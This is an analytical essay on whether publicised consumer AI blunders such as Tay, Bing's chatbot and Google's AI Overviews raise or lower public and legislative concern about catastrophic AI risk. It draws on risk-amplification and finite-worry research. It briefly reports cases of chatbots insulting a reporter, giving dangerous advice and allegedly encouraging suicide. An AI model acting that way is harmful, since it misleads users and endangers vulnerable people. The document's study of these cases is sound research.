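# How Consumer AI Blunders Shape Public and Policy Perception of AI Risk

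## Consumer AI blunders and the question they raise

A consumer AI blunder is a publicised failure of an AI product that ordinary people use. It is embarrassing and easy to understand, and usually does little direct harm. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had steered it into posting racist abuse. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot likened an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to the agency's story on NBC DFW. For years chatbots also miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) points out is an easy task for a child.

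Over the same years, scientists, company heads and some lawmakers discussed the far graver possibility that AI could kill people on a vast scale or permanently escape human control. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many people have watched a chatbot fail at spelling. Do such mistakes change what they think about extinction from AI, which no one has seen happen, and do they change what their legislators do?

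### Blunders, serious incidents and catastrophic risk

Publicity belongs in the definition of a blunder because a failure that nobody hears of cannot change opinion. Ease of understanding matters for a similar reason. A flaw in how a bank's credit model weighs postcodes may hurt more people than Tay did, but it takes a page to explain and nobody shares it as a screenshot. The strawberry mistake needs no explanation, which must be part of why it has lasted so long. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple 'how many "r"s* (2026) reported that in April 2026 ChatGPT's official account on X announced "at long last" that the chatbot could count the letters. Users soon replied with its wrong count for "cranberry".

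It is easy to see that a language model has miscounted letters, but much harder to understand why. Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that are often longer than a letter, and many researchers blame the miscounting on this. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* reviews that explanation and a rival one based on model size, and concludes that the cause is still poorly understood. People who see the mistake therefore have to guess what it means.

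A serious incident is an event in which an AI system does substantial harm, or nearly does. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself) that breaks into a real company's systems is an example. Legal definitions run along similar lines. The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act lists four outcomes that make an incident serious:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
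- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives a close parallel for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow. It classifies near misses separately, as "AI hazards". That makes sense for a reporting system that counts harms, but less so for a study of public concern, since news of a near miss reaches the same readers as news of actual harm.

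The OECD also has a broader class of "AI incidents". Perset and Aranda count damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. Read literally, that makes Tay an incident because it damaged Microsoft's reputation. Since a blunder can therefore be an incident in the OECD's sense, the distinction that matters here is between blunders and serious incidents, which differ in the size of the harm.

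Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It differs in kind from a blunder or a serious incident because it is a judgement about what might happen, not an event that has happened. Other writers and lawmakers use "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the largest models that is archived in AGORA, sets the threshold at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps the word for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population (some 800 million people) and still allow recovery, and it classes extinction and permanent disempowerment as "existential". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves its top category, "strict" loss of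 control, for harm that no later action could repair. In a poll question or a bill, "catastrophic" may refer to any of these, so an answer about one is weak evidence about the others.

Some philosophers and researchers distrust the division between catastrophic harms and other harms from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the best conception of the field draws no sharp disciplinary boundary between them. That may well be right about how researchers should organise their work. But we can still ask whether silly failures affect people's fear of extinction, because the two are distinct even if many cases fall between them.

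### Two hard cases

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot gave instructions for claiming a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travel. The airline did not allow claims after travel, as stated on another page of the same website. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot gave. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this argument "a remarkable submission" and found for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

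The case qualifies as a blunder because the loss was real but small, and the story is simple enough to tell in a sentence. The OECD's definition would count the loss, since financial harm falls under harm to property. It is less clear whether the chatbot was AI in the current sense. The airline never told the tribunal what sort of chatbot it ran, and the conversation took place some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older scripted chatbot with an error in its script. That hardly matters for a study of perception, as long as readers took it for AI.

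Encouraging someone to harm themselves is a different kind of failure from misspelling a word, even if the same chatbot does both. Fortune (2025) reported on a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, which alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how severe his conversations with ChatGPT had become and did not end them. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reported that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over her daughter's death. Neither case concerns a blunder. If the allegations are true, both cases are serious incidents under the EU's and the OECD's definitions, which include deaths that a system indirectly leads to. If they are false, the chatbot did not cause the deaths.

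Excluding grave harms has a practical purpose. If a researcher counted deaths as blunders and then found that blunders raise concern, the deaths might account for the whole effect. Grave harms from consumer products already draw political attention of their own. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October 2026, with many claims similar to those Meta had settled that August. People may also associate these harms more closely with catastrophic risk. The Raines' lawyer told Fortune that the case would test whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous product out "to try to win the AI race", and people who fear catastrophe worry about the same race.

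### What a blunder might do to concern about catastrophe

Blunders might crowd out catastrophic risk, meaning that attention to blunders lowers attention to catastrophe or concern about it. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. If a committee holds only one AI hearing in the spring and spends it on chatbots' wrong answers, it has no hearing left that season for extinction risk, even if its members think extinction is as likely as they did before. If blunders have this effect, people who want rules against catastrophe have reason to dread the next viral screenshot, and a legislature would do well to give the two subjects separate hearings or separate staff.

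Blunders might instead prime concern about catastrophic risk, because attention to one risk makes a related risk easier to think of. A person who has just read about Bing's insults may find it easier to imagine a more capable machine that its makers cannot restrain. Blunders would then help build public support for catastrophic-risk policy. That support could fade, though, because companies fix blunders, or at least the famous ones. Someone who became concerned when a chatbot miscounted the r's in "strawberry" could stop worrying once it counts them correctly. Campaigners might also be tempted to play up trivial failures they know to be poor evidence of catastrophic risk.

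Consumer AI blunders might also have no effect on how people see catastrophic risk. People may class chatbot mistakes with bad satnav directions and treat extinction as a separate matter. In that case, consumer advocates and people who worry about catastrophe need not fear each other's publicity, and those arguing for rules on catastrophic risk have to find their own evidence and audience. However, an average effect of zero can mislead. If half the public concludes that AI is too stupid to be dangerous and the other half concludes that nobody is in charge of it, a survey may show no overall change even though both groups have changed their views considerably. The two groups would then want different things from their representatives.

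### Four measures of concern

"Concern" can refer to at least four things a survey might measure. Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks an outcome is. Stated worry is how troubled they say they are by it. Salience is how high the issue ranks among everything a person or legislature attends to. Support for regulation is whether a person would back a rule, which may depend heavily on the rule.

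Suppose a pollster asks a nurse how likely it is that AI will wipe out humanity this century. She says two per cent, but also says she is very worried. Her answers are consistent. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and a two per cent chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 160 million. When asked about the most important problem facing the country, she names rents, then hospital waiting times, and doesn't mention AI. Finally, she agrees that the government should make companies test their most powerful models, because it sounds sensible and she wouldn't have to do anything. Her answers on likelihood and salience make her look unconcerned, while her answers on worry and regulation make her look like an activist. Her brother thinks an AI catastrophe is quite probable, but he sees no use in worrying about it and opposes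 any new regulator because he trusts the government even less than the companies.

A blunder could shift one of these measures without changing the others. A month of chatbot jokes might move AI up the nurse's list of topics and also lower her two per cent to one. She would then show both crowding out and priming, each on a different measure.

Existing surveys rarely cover all four. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 people in the United States hypothetical failures of an invented chatbot. They asked which kinds of failure people knew of, how likely people thought them, and who should deal with the risks. The last question is related to support for regulation but doesn't measure it, because a person can hold the government responsible for a problem and still oppose a particular bill to address it.

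### The chain from event to law

A blunder can alter policy on catastrophic risk through public opinion only if someone reports or shares it, the audience concludes something from it about AI in general, that conclusion changes concern about catastrophe on at least one of the four measures, and lawmakers respond. Much of the theory for this sequence comes from the social amplification of risk framework, a 1988 account of how people and institutions strengthen or weaken signals of danger. No study appears to have followed a blunder through every step, so the available evidence covers the steps separately.

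| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Event to coverage | Journalists and users pick the failure up and pass it on | Studies of news and social media |
| Coverage to inference | The audience draws a conclusion about AI from the failure | Experiments that show people an AI's mistake; surveys of which failures people recognise |
| Inference to concern | The conclusion changes likelihood, worry, salience or support for regulation, as these apply to catastrophe | Experiments that set one AI risk against another; opinion polls over time |
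| Concern to action | Lawmakers propose, pass, weaken or drop a rule | Case histories of legislation |

The Bing episode shows how much can happen between a chatbot's blunder and any change in opinion or policy. The press covered it immediately, and Microsoft's explanations then supported two different conclusions. In *The new Bing & Edge*, the company wrote that very long sessions can confuse the model, which suggests that the machine is feeble. It also described the chatbot's replies as being in a "style we didn't intend", which suggests that its maker does not control it. Not everyone was alarmed. Fortune (2023) noted that Elon Musk, who had warned about AI before, reacted with apparent approval, possibly as a joke. Microsoft responded by limiting sessions to five exchanges, which required no legislation. The extinction statement followed about three and a half months later, but the order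 of the dates is not evidence that Bing led to it, and the statement's best-known signatories already knew about the risks of AI.

The links need separate study because an experiment might find a strong effect at one link and still leave open both the size and the direction of the total effect. Suppose that influence passes only along this chain, that effects combine linearly, and that each link transmits 0.3 (an invented figure) of the effect that reaches it. The event's effect on concern is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, and its effect on legislation is 0.0081. A change of that size would not stand out in an ordinary poll of a thousand people, where sampling error alone is about three percentage points. If the audience's inference lowers concern, the third link is negative, so the total effect is too, and heavier coverage makes the fall in concern larger.

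Blunders can also influence lawmakers directly, without first changing public opinion. Lawmakers read the news and use chatbots themselves, and a senator who has caught a chatbot inventing a citation may draw conclusions about AI well before any constituent writes in. Case histories can show how this leads to policy action, but opinion polls would miss it.

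## The social amplification of risk framework

The public worries intensely about some dangers that technical experts rate as minor, and tolerates others that the same experts consider far worse. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain both patterns with a single framework. The social amplification of risk framework (SARF) covers most of the steps by which a blunder can lead to a law.

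Experts usually measure risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as one certain death. Most people do not treat the two as equal. They also care whether the people exposed chose the risk and can influence it, how familiar it is, and whether it could kill many at once. Kasperson and colleagues took these concerns seriously. They argued that the technical measure leaves out things that matter, such as fairness, but accepted that intuition has biases too.

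Their clearest case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner, increased opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter regulation. They thought it might even have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. By contrast, the public took little interest in indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, although the dangers of all three were well documented. They called this reverse pattern attenuation.

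### From event to ripple

The word "amplification" comes from communications theory, where it covers weakening a signal as well as strengthening it. In SARF, an event such as an accident or a contamination report gives off signals, or information about the danger. Some people receive these signals through direct experience, but most receive them through what Kasperson and colleagues called "stations": scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends, coworkers, and anyone else who hears the news and repeats it.

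Each station passes on only a fraction of what it receives. A reporter with forty screenshots of chatbot errors may print three. Readers get a lighter story than the full set would give if she picks the funniest, or a graver one if she picks those about medicine. She also has to interpret the errors, often with rules of thumb, and decide whether anyone deserves blame. Readers then go through similar steps, compare their interpretations with those of people they trust, and either tolerate the risk or do something about it.

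Kasperson and colleagues named four features of the information itself that can strengthen a signal. The first is volume, which they thought could raise concern even when the content is accurate or reassuring. The second is public dispute between experts, which makes people doubt that anyone understands the danger. The third is drama, because dramatic reports are easier to remember. The fourth is symbolism, as when nuclear energy brings mushroom clouds to mind.

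The response can then spread far beyond the people who were in danger, which the framework compares to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. French cheesemakers at first celebrated their rivals' misfortune, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 per cent, regardless of producer. A response can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are the riskiest phases of operation.

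Ripple effects can spread from one technology to another through distrust of the people in charge. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, describe workshops in which members of the British public discussed ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants trusted assurances about these methods less because they remembered officials saying that fracking for gas was safe. The evidence comes from discussions, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A chatbot's mistake could plausibly raise worry about far more powerful systems in the same way, because the same few companies vouch for both.

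Attenuation works through the same stations, and some of it is necessary because nobody could function while attending to every danger that science has documented. But attenuation can also delay protection. Cantor and colleagues, whose research the 2022 article reviews, applied SARF to the American opioid crisis and found that public responses stayed muted before 2011 even as warning signals grew, which allowed the crisis to expand.

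### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who co-wrote the 1988 paper, had spent years studying which qualities make a hazard frightening. *The Psychology of Risk* (Slovic, 2009) lists the scales on which people rated hazards, including whether exposure is voluntary, whether the harm is delayed, and whether scientists understand the hazard. Slovic's research grouped such ratings into two broad dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects, or poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed.

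A comic chatbot error scores low on dread because it kills nobody and the user can close the chat. Its score on unfamiliarity depends on whether people think they are judging the error or the system that made it. The error is immediate and obvious, but the system is new to many users, and even researchers cannot fully explain why language models miscount letters. An AI catastrophe would score high on both dimensions, since it would kill people on a huge scale and nobody has experienced one.

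Slovic's idea of signal value explains how a harmless event could affect how people judge the risk of a terrible one. An event has high signal value if people take it as new information about how likely similar or worse mishaps are. Kasperson and colleagues contrasted a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The wreck may kill many people and still cause little wider disturbance, because people know how trains work and that they sometimes crash. The reactor accident may hurt no one, but it can suggest that the operators don't understand or control the reactor.

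A chatbot's blunder resembles the Three Mile Island accident in that the technology is unfamiliar. However, people who heard about Three Mile Island already knew how bad a reactor accident could get. Someone who has never thought that AI could cause a catastrophe will not see a blunder as a warning of one. If that is right, a blunder should have more signal value among people who already find an AI catastrophe plausible.

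Another difficulty is that people can conclude from a silly mistake, as with Bing's insults, either that the maker has lost control of the system or that the system is too weak to do much damage. Slovic's definition of signal value covers only news that makes worse mishaps seem more likely, so it leaves out the second conclusion, which makes them seem less likely. Reactor accidents rarely raise this problem, because people don't take a leak as evidence that a reactor is too weak to be dangerous.

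### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search results in the United States. One recommended eating rocks. Another advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to stir "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into the sauce (Roytburg, 2024, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*).

Google published its own explanation at the end of the month. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, the summaries draw on web pages that its search engine ranks highly, so they seldom invent things the way a chatbot does. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. The rock advice began as satire, which a geological software company had republished. Hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, so the system used one of the few pages that addressed the question.

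Google also reported that practically nobody had searched for the rock question before the screenshots spread. If so, almost everyone who saw the answer saw it as a shared joke rather than as advice. The direct hazard was tiny even before anyone intervened, but the signal reached a large audience.

Social media users were the first stations, and they added signals as well as passing them on. Google complained of a very large number of faked screenshots, including some that appeared to show an overview giving dangerous answers about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and denied that those answers had ever appeared. Fakes do not account for the whole episode, however, because NBC News journalists easily reproduced several of the viral errors and found new ones, according to Editor & Publisher's summary of their report.

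Journalists then turned a collection of jokes into a story about safety. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) opened with an overview's claim that astronauts had met cats on the moon, but soon turned to experts who worried about people searching in an emergency. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, pointed out that people under stress are more likely to take the first answer they see. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had asked how many American presidents were Muslim and received the false answer that Barack Obama was one. She told the agency that the system was "not smart enough" to see that its source did not support the claim, and that offering the feature was irresponsible. From this one error, she drew a conclusion about the system's ability and also criticised the managers, and readers could have taken away either point or both.

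The choice of example could also reverse the signal readers received about the feature's safety. The AP's reporters asked the system what to do about a snake bite and showed the answer to a biology professor, who found it impressively thorough. The newsletter Indicator listed a botched remedy for a rattlesnake bite among the feature's more worrying failures. Both accounts may be accurate, since the answers can vary with the question's wording and from one attempt to the next.

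Google was also a station, and it tried to weaken the signal by calling the failing queries uncommon. It said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts harmful or obscene content, not all false answers. Google gave no accuracy rate and said only that the overviews were about as accurate as an older search feature. Kasperson and colleagues had warned that official comparisons can backfire, because regulators who say that a contaminant poses only a very low risk compared with other risks may seem not to care about the people who will be harmed.

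The clearest ripple effects were on the product itself. Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts. BrightEdge, a marketing firm, estimated that the share of searches showing an overview fell from 84 per cent to 15 per cent. Roytburg reports both this estimate and Google's objection that the firm's queries were not representative, so the size of the cut is uncertain.

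Coverage of the mistake also helped to repeat it. According to Roytburg, The Verge found that the search engine, when asked how much glue to put on pizza, gave the same advice and now cited a Business Insider article about the mistake. Fortune's reporters tried similar searches and got no overview, so Google may have fixed the problem by then. While it lasted, the problem was a small AI counterpart to the restarted reactors, because the response to a risk slightly increased the risk.

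These accounts describe mockery, expert alarm and a product change, but no new law. None of the journalists asked a sample of the public whether the glue-on-pizza advice had changed people's views of AI or of extinction risk. The episode shows how a blunder becomes news and how a company reacts, but not whether it changed anyone's concern about catastrophe.

### Passing a risk along a chain of people

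Psychologists have tested one part of SARF in the laboratory by studying what happens to a message about a risk as it passes from person to person. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of participants in Germany and analysed up to ten people in each. The topic was triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent that almost none of the participants knew anything about. The first person in a chain read six articles giving different views of it, spending three minutes on each, and then talked freely with the second person, who then talked with the third, and so on.

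Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, only three of the 30 pieces of information in the first conversation reached the end, all distorted. The conversations also moved to different topics in different chains, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another. Negative statements survived better than positive ones. The curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data imply that by the tenth position, about 24 per cent of the initial number of negative statements remained, compared with 11 per cent for positive ones.

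People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements and keep the alarming ones, and people who were less worried tended to do the opposite. The link was modest (a correlation of 0.25). What people heard then influenced what they believed. In the researchers' model, a listener's new perception of the risk is

new view = old view + s × (message − old view)

where both views run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), "message" is the share of negative statements among those that take a side, and *s* is the strength of social influence. The experiment gave an estimate of 0.45 for *s*. A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 per cent negative would move to 0.58, and would then tend to pass on a message that fits the new view.

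The researchers used this rule to simulate longer chains. A neutral message gradually became alarming in a worried group and reassuring in an unworried one. Even among neutral people, random changes could make a neutral message alarming or reassuring. The effect of a group's existing views matters more for blunders than the finding that bad news survives, because the experiment's participants already leaned towards concern (the simulations that matched the experiment used an average starting view of 0.65). If the model carries over to AI, a group that finds chatbots ridiculous would retell the glue story as a joke about a useless machine, while a group that fears AI would retell it as a warning.

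Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread makes the effect stronger. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, seven on nuclear energy and seven on food additives. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, and everyone wrote a message for the next person. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches of three people. The sixth person in one branch read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other saw only the message.

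On average, 74 per cent of the statements that took a side on nuclear energy, the more dreaded topic, were negative, compared with 65 per cent for food additives. The share of negative statements rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. However, a test comparing the two trends found no significant difference, so the analysis gives only weak support to Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics. Dread also had no detectable effect on opinions, as perceived risk increased by a similar amount for both topics.

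Giving people the balanced articles again cut the rate of distorted statements in their messages from 61 to 20 per cent. It did not significantly reduce the negativity of messages about nuclear energy, although with only seven chains the study could have missed a moderate reduction. People who already knew more about the topic changed their opinions less.

Food additives are closer than nuclear energy to a comic chatbot error, at least in how much dread they cause, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that retelling alone would make a blunder sound steadily more alarming. The direction of the effect can also vary. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports that stress weakened amplification in an experiment that reused the triclosan articles.

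Two features of these experiments limit what they can show about viral failures. Participants had to pass something on, so the results cannot explain why people share one chatbot error and ignore many others. They also had to put the message in their own words, whereas a screenshot can be shared unchanged. The chains are therefore a better model of conversations about the glue answer than of the posts where people first saw it.

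### Criticisms and replies

Calling a risk "amplified" seems to imply that someone knows its proper size. Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised this objection in 1988, and a blog post from the James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* restates it. Researchers can count how often people mention a virus on Twitter, but SARF gives them no way to tell how many mentions are too many. In the framework, "amplified" can also mean either that people talk more about a risk or that the danger itself has grown. The post points out that a neglected danger may get less discussion and do more harm, as with the fire risk in London's Grenfell Tower.

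The original paper partly anticipated the objection. It denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, and held that the public's response helps to determine what the risk is. But it also stated its puzzle in terms of dangers that experts assess as minor, which makes the experts' assessment the standard after all. In 2022, Kasperson and colleagues pointed to work by Busby, Duckett and others that studies how groups interpret one another's responses to risk, rather than who is right. This is a sensible change of subject, but it doesn't supply the missing scale, and the 2022 article still introduces amplification through risks that experts consider low.

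Experts can agree that the advice to put glue on pizza did little direct harm. But they disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can say whether the public worries about it too much or too little. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking whether concern after a blunder is higher or lower than it would have been without one. They need a good estimate of that baseline, but they don't need to know the true risk.

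A more damaging criticism is that SARF can explain nearly any outcome after the fact. An analyst could have called the AI Overviews episode amplification if Congress had held hearings, or attenuation if everyone had laughed and moved on. "The Social Amplification of Risk: A Conceptual Framework" (1988) left open whether a future theory could predict public responses. By 2022 Kasperson and colleagues described SARF as "not a predictive theory" and defended it as a way to organise evidence and find hypotheses to test. That concession seems right. Researchers can test particular claims within the framework, as the chain experiments did, but confirming one claim does not confirm the whole framework.

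Amplification may affect perceived benefits for longer than it affects perceived risk. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* summarises Frewer, Miles and Marsh's non-laboratory study of genetically modified food. Perceived risk rose when media attention increased and appeared to fall when it declined, but perceived benefits remained lower for at least a year after the initial coverage. A survey that measured only perceived risk would have missed this lasting change. Similarly, an AI blunder might leave fear unchanged but reduce people's confidence that the technology is worth having.

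SARF also dates from a time when most risk news came from newspapers and broadcasters. Its list of stations always included friends and colleagues, so it already covered ordinary people passing on signals. Kasperson and colleagues accept that ranking algorithms are a harder problem. The algorithms promote some posts and bury others, and platforms profit from content that provokes outrage. People also use risk debates for their own ends, such as self-promotion. In their 2022 article, Kasperson and colleagues ask whether amplification under these conditions is still "social" and leave the question to future research.

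Wide circulation may not mean much concern either. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* reports Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that social media can spread a message further without a matching increase in amplification. Comic blunders are an obvious case because many people share them for the joke, so a count of shares would exaggerate the glue answer's effect on views of risk. AI Overviews also added a kind of station that the 1988 list lacks, since a search engine that summarises news coverage of its own mistakes is both the source of the risk and a channel for information about it.

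### Predictions for AI blunders

Within these limits, SARF still supports some definite predictions. A blunder's direct harm should be a poor guide to the reaction. A mistake that people read as evidence of careless or helpless management should cause more concern than an equally silly one they attribute to a known quirk. It should also hurt uninvolved companies, as the Swiss recall hurt French cheesemakers. These effects should weaken as people become familiar with a type of mistake. The hundredth miscounted word is more like a train wreck than a reactor accident, because by then everybody knows that chatbots make such mistakes.

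That last expectation could prove wrong if the systems keep changing. People who are used to a chatbot's spelling mistakes may not be used to an agent that deletes their files, even if the same company makes both. Each new kind of product could make AI somewhat unfamiliar again.

SARF is much less useful for predicting how large an effect will be or which of many errors will become famous. It also doesn't establish whether AI blunders raise or lower concern about catastrophic risk. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that repeated stories direct attention towards one problem and away from competing ones, which for AI would mean that blunders draw attention away from catastrophic risk. In the same paper, they suggested that Three Mile Island had raised concern about other technologies, and a similar effect in AI would mean that blunders increase concern about catastrophic risk. The paper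 gives no rule for deciding which effect would be larger.

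## How a small failure could lower or raise concern about catastrophe

Psychologists and political scientists have worked out more specific mechanisms than the social amplification framework offers, and have tested most of them on other dangers, such as pandemics, hurricanes and chemical waste. These mechanisms mostly concern how people's conclusions about an event affect what they worry about. Evidence from other risks can show that an effect on opinion about AI is plausible, but not how large it would be.

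### Limited worry and limited attention

The best-known argument for crowding out is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Weber (2006) cautioned scientists who wanted the public to be more frightened of global warming. When worry about one risk goes up, she warned, concern about others goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She credited the finding to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, but their 1991 research was about why people prefer to spread emotional events out over time. They proposed that people have limited emotional resources for coping with such events.

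Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, tested the idea on farmers in Argentina. The farmers faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios and rated their worry about politics, the climate, supply prices and crop prices from 0 to 10. When the second scenario added a forecast of bad weather, worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

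The correlations are weak evidence for a shared limit on worry. A farmer whose land is prone to drought has good reason to worry more about rain than about taxes, regardless of how much he can worry overall. The fall in political worry is harder to dismiss, but the farmers rated worries that all affected one decision, and a bad forecast may simply make taxes matter less to the choice of crop.

COVID-19 provided a much larger test of whether worry is finite. If it is, the pandemic should have substantially reduced people's worry about climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people's view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you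 and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans grew very slightly. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

Over the same period, people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent in the following months.

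That survey measured seriousness and belief, which are not quite the same as worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. More worry about one hazard went with more worry about the other. The study provides some of the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, and Weber, the hypothesis's best-known advocate, was one of the researchers.

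Sisco and colleagues found that seeing the hazards as connected did not fully explain why people's two worries rose together. People did see a resemblance, though. In the survey behind *Credible Threat*, they rated a coronavirus pandemic and climate change as similar risks in many ways.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, by contrast, interpret their results as support for finite worry. When COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, they found fewer tweets about climate change, and less fear and anger in those tweets. But the number of tweets measures attention rather than worry. The change in tone is closer to a measure of worry, although the people tweeting about climate change during the pandemic may not have been the same people as before. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry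 about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

People's attention does seem to be limited, but it is doubtful that their capacity for worry is. A blunder is therefore more likely to draw attention away from catastrophic AI risk than to reduce the worry people report in polls. If a pandemic barely affected concern about the climate, a chatbot that recommends glue on pizza is unlikely to make people much less worried about extinction. Any effect on attention may also be temporary. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) describes earlier research in which attention to climate change recovered towards its pre-pandemic level, and most blunders hold the public's interest for far less time than COVID-19 did.

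However, worry about climate change may be unusually hard to displace. Evensen and colleagues suggest that, after years of publicity, climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worries. Catastrophic AI risk is a newer concern, so people may drop it more easily.

Even a temporary loss of salience can matter for policy. According to *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026), most American adults are concerned about climate change, but only a minority call it a top priority for the government. From year to year, the share who prioritize the climate has tended to fall when the share who prioritize the economy rises (a correlation of −0.77). This correlation doesn't establish that one concern displaces the other, because a recession or an election might move both, but it fits the pattern from the pandemic, when people kept a concern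 but ranked it lower.

### Competition for space in the news

A news bulletin has a fixed length, so editors limit what gets attention before the public does. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) describes experiments from 1980 and 1981 in which researchers paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what the residents believed were recordings of the previous evening's news. The researchers had secretly added stories on a chosen problem, usually removing another story to make room.

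In the first experiment, 13 people saw several reports on weaknesses in American defence and 15 saw none. The group that saw the reports ranked defence sixth among eight national problems before the broadcasts and second afterwards. Political scientists call this effect agenda-setting. The amount of coverage a problem gets influences how important people think it is, whatever they think should be done about it.

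Crowding out would also require the other seven problems to lose importance. In the published scores, five of the seven did worse in the defence group than in the control group, with the largest gap for pollution. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 28 people the experiment could have detected only very large ones. The experiment is good evidence that coverage raises an issue's importance, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens to the issues left out.

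The second experiment raised the importance participants gave to defence and pollution, but not to inflation, which already averaged 18.5 on a scale that stopped at 20. Similarly, a week of jokes about chatbots should do little to lower concern about AI catastrophe in someone who already ranks it near the bottom of the list.

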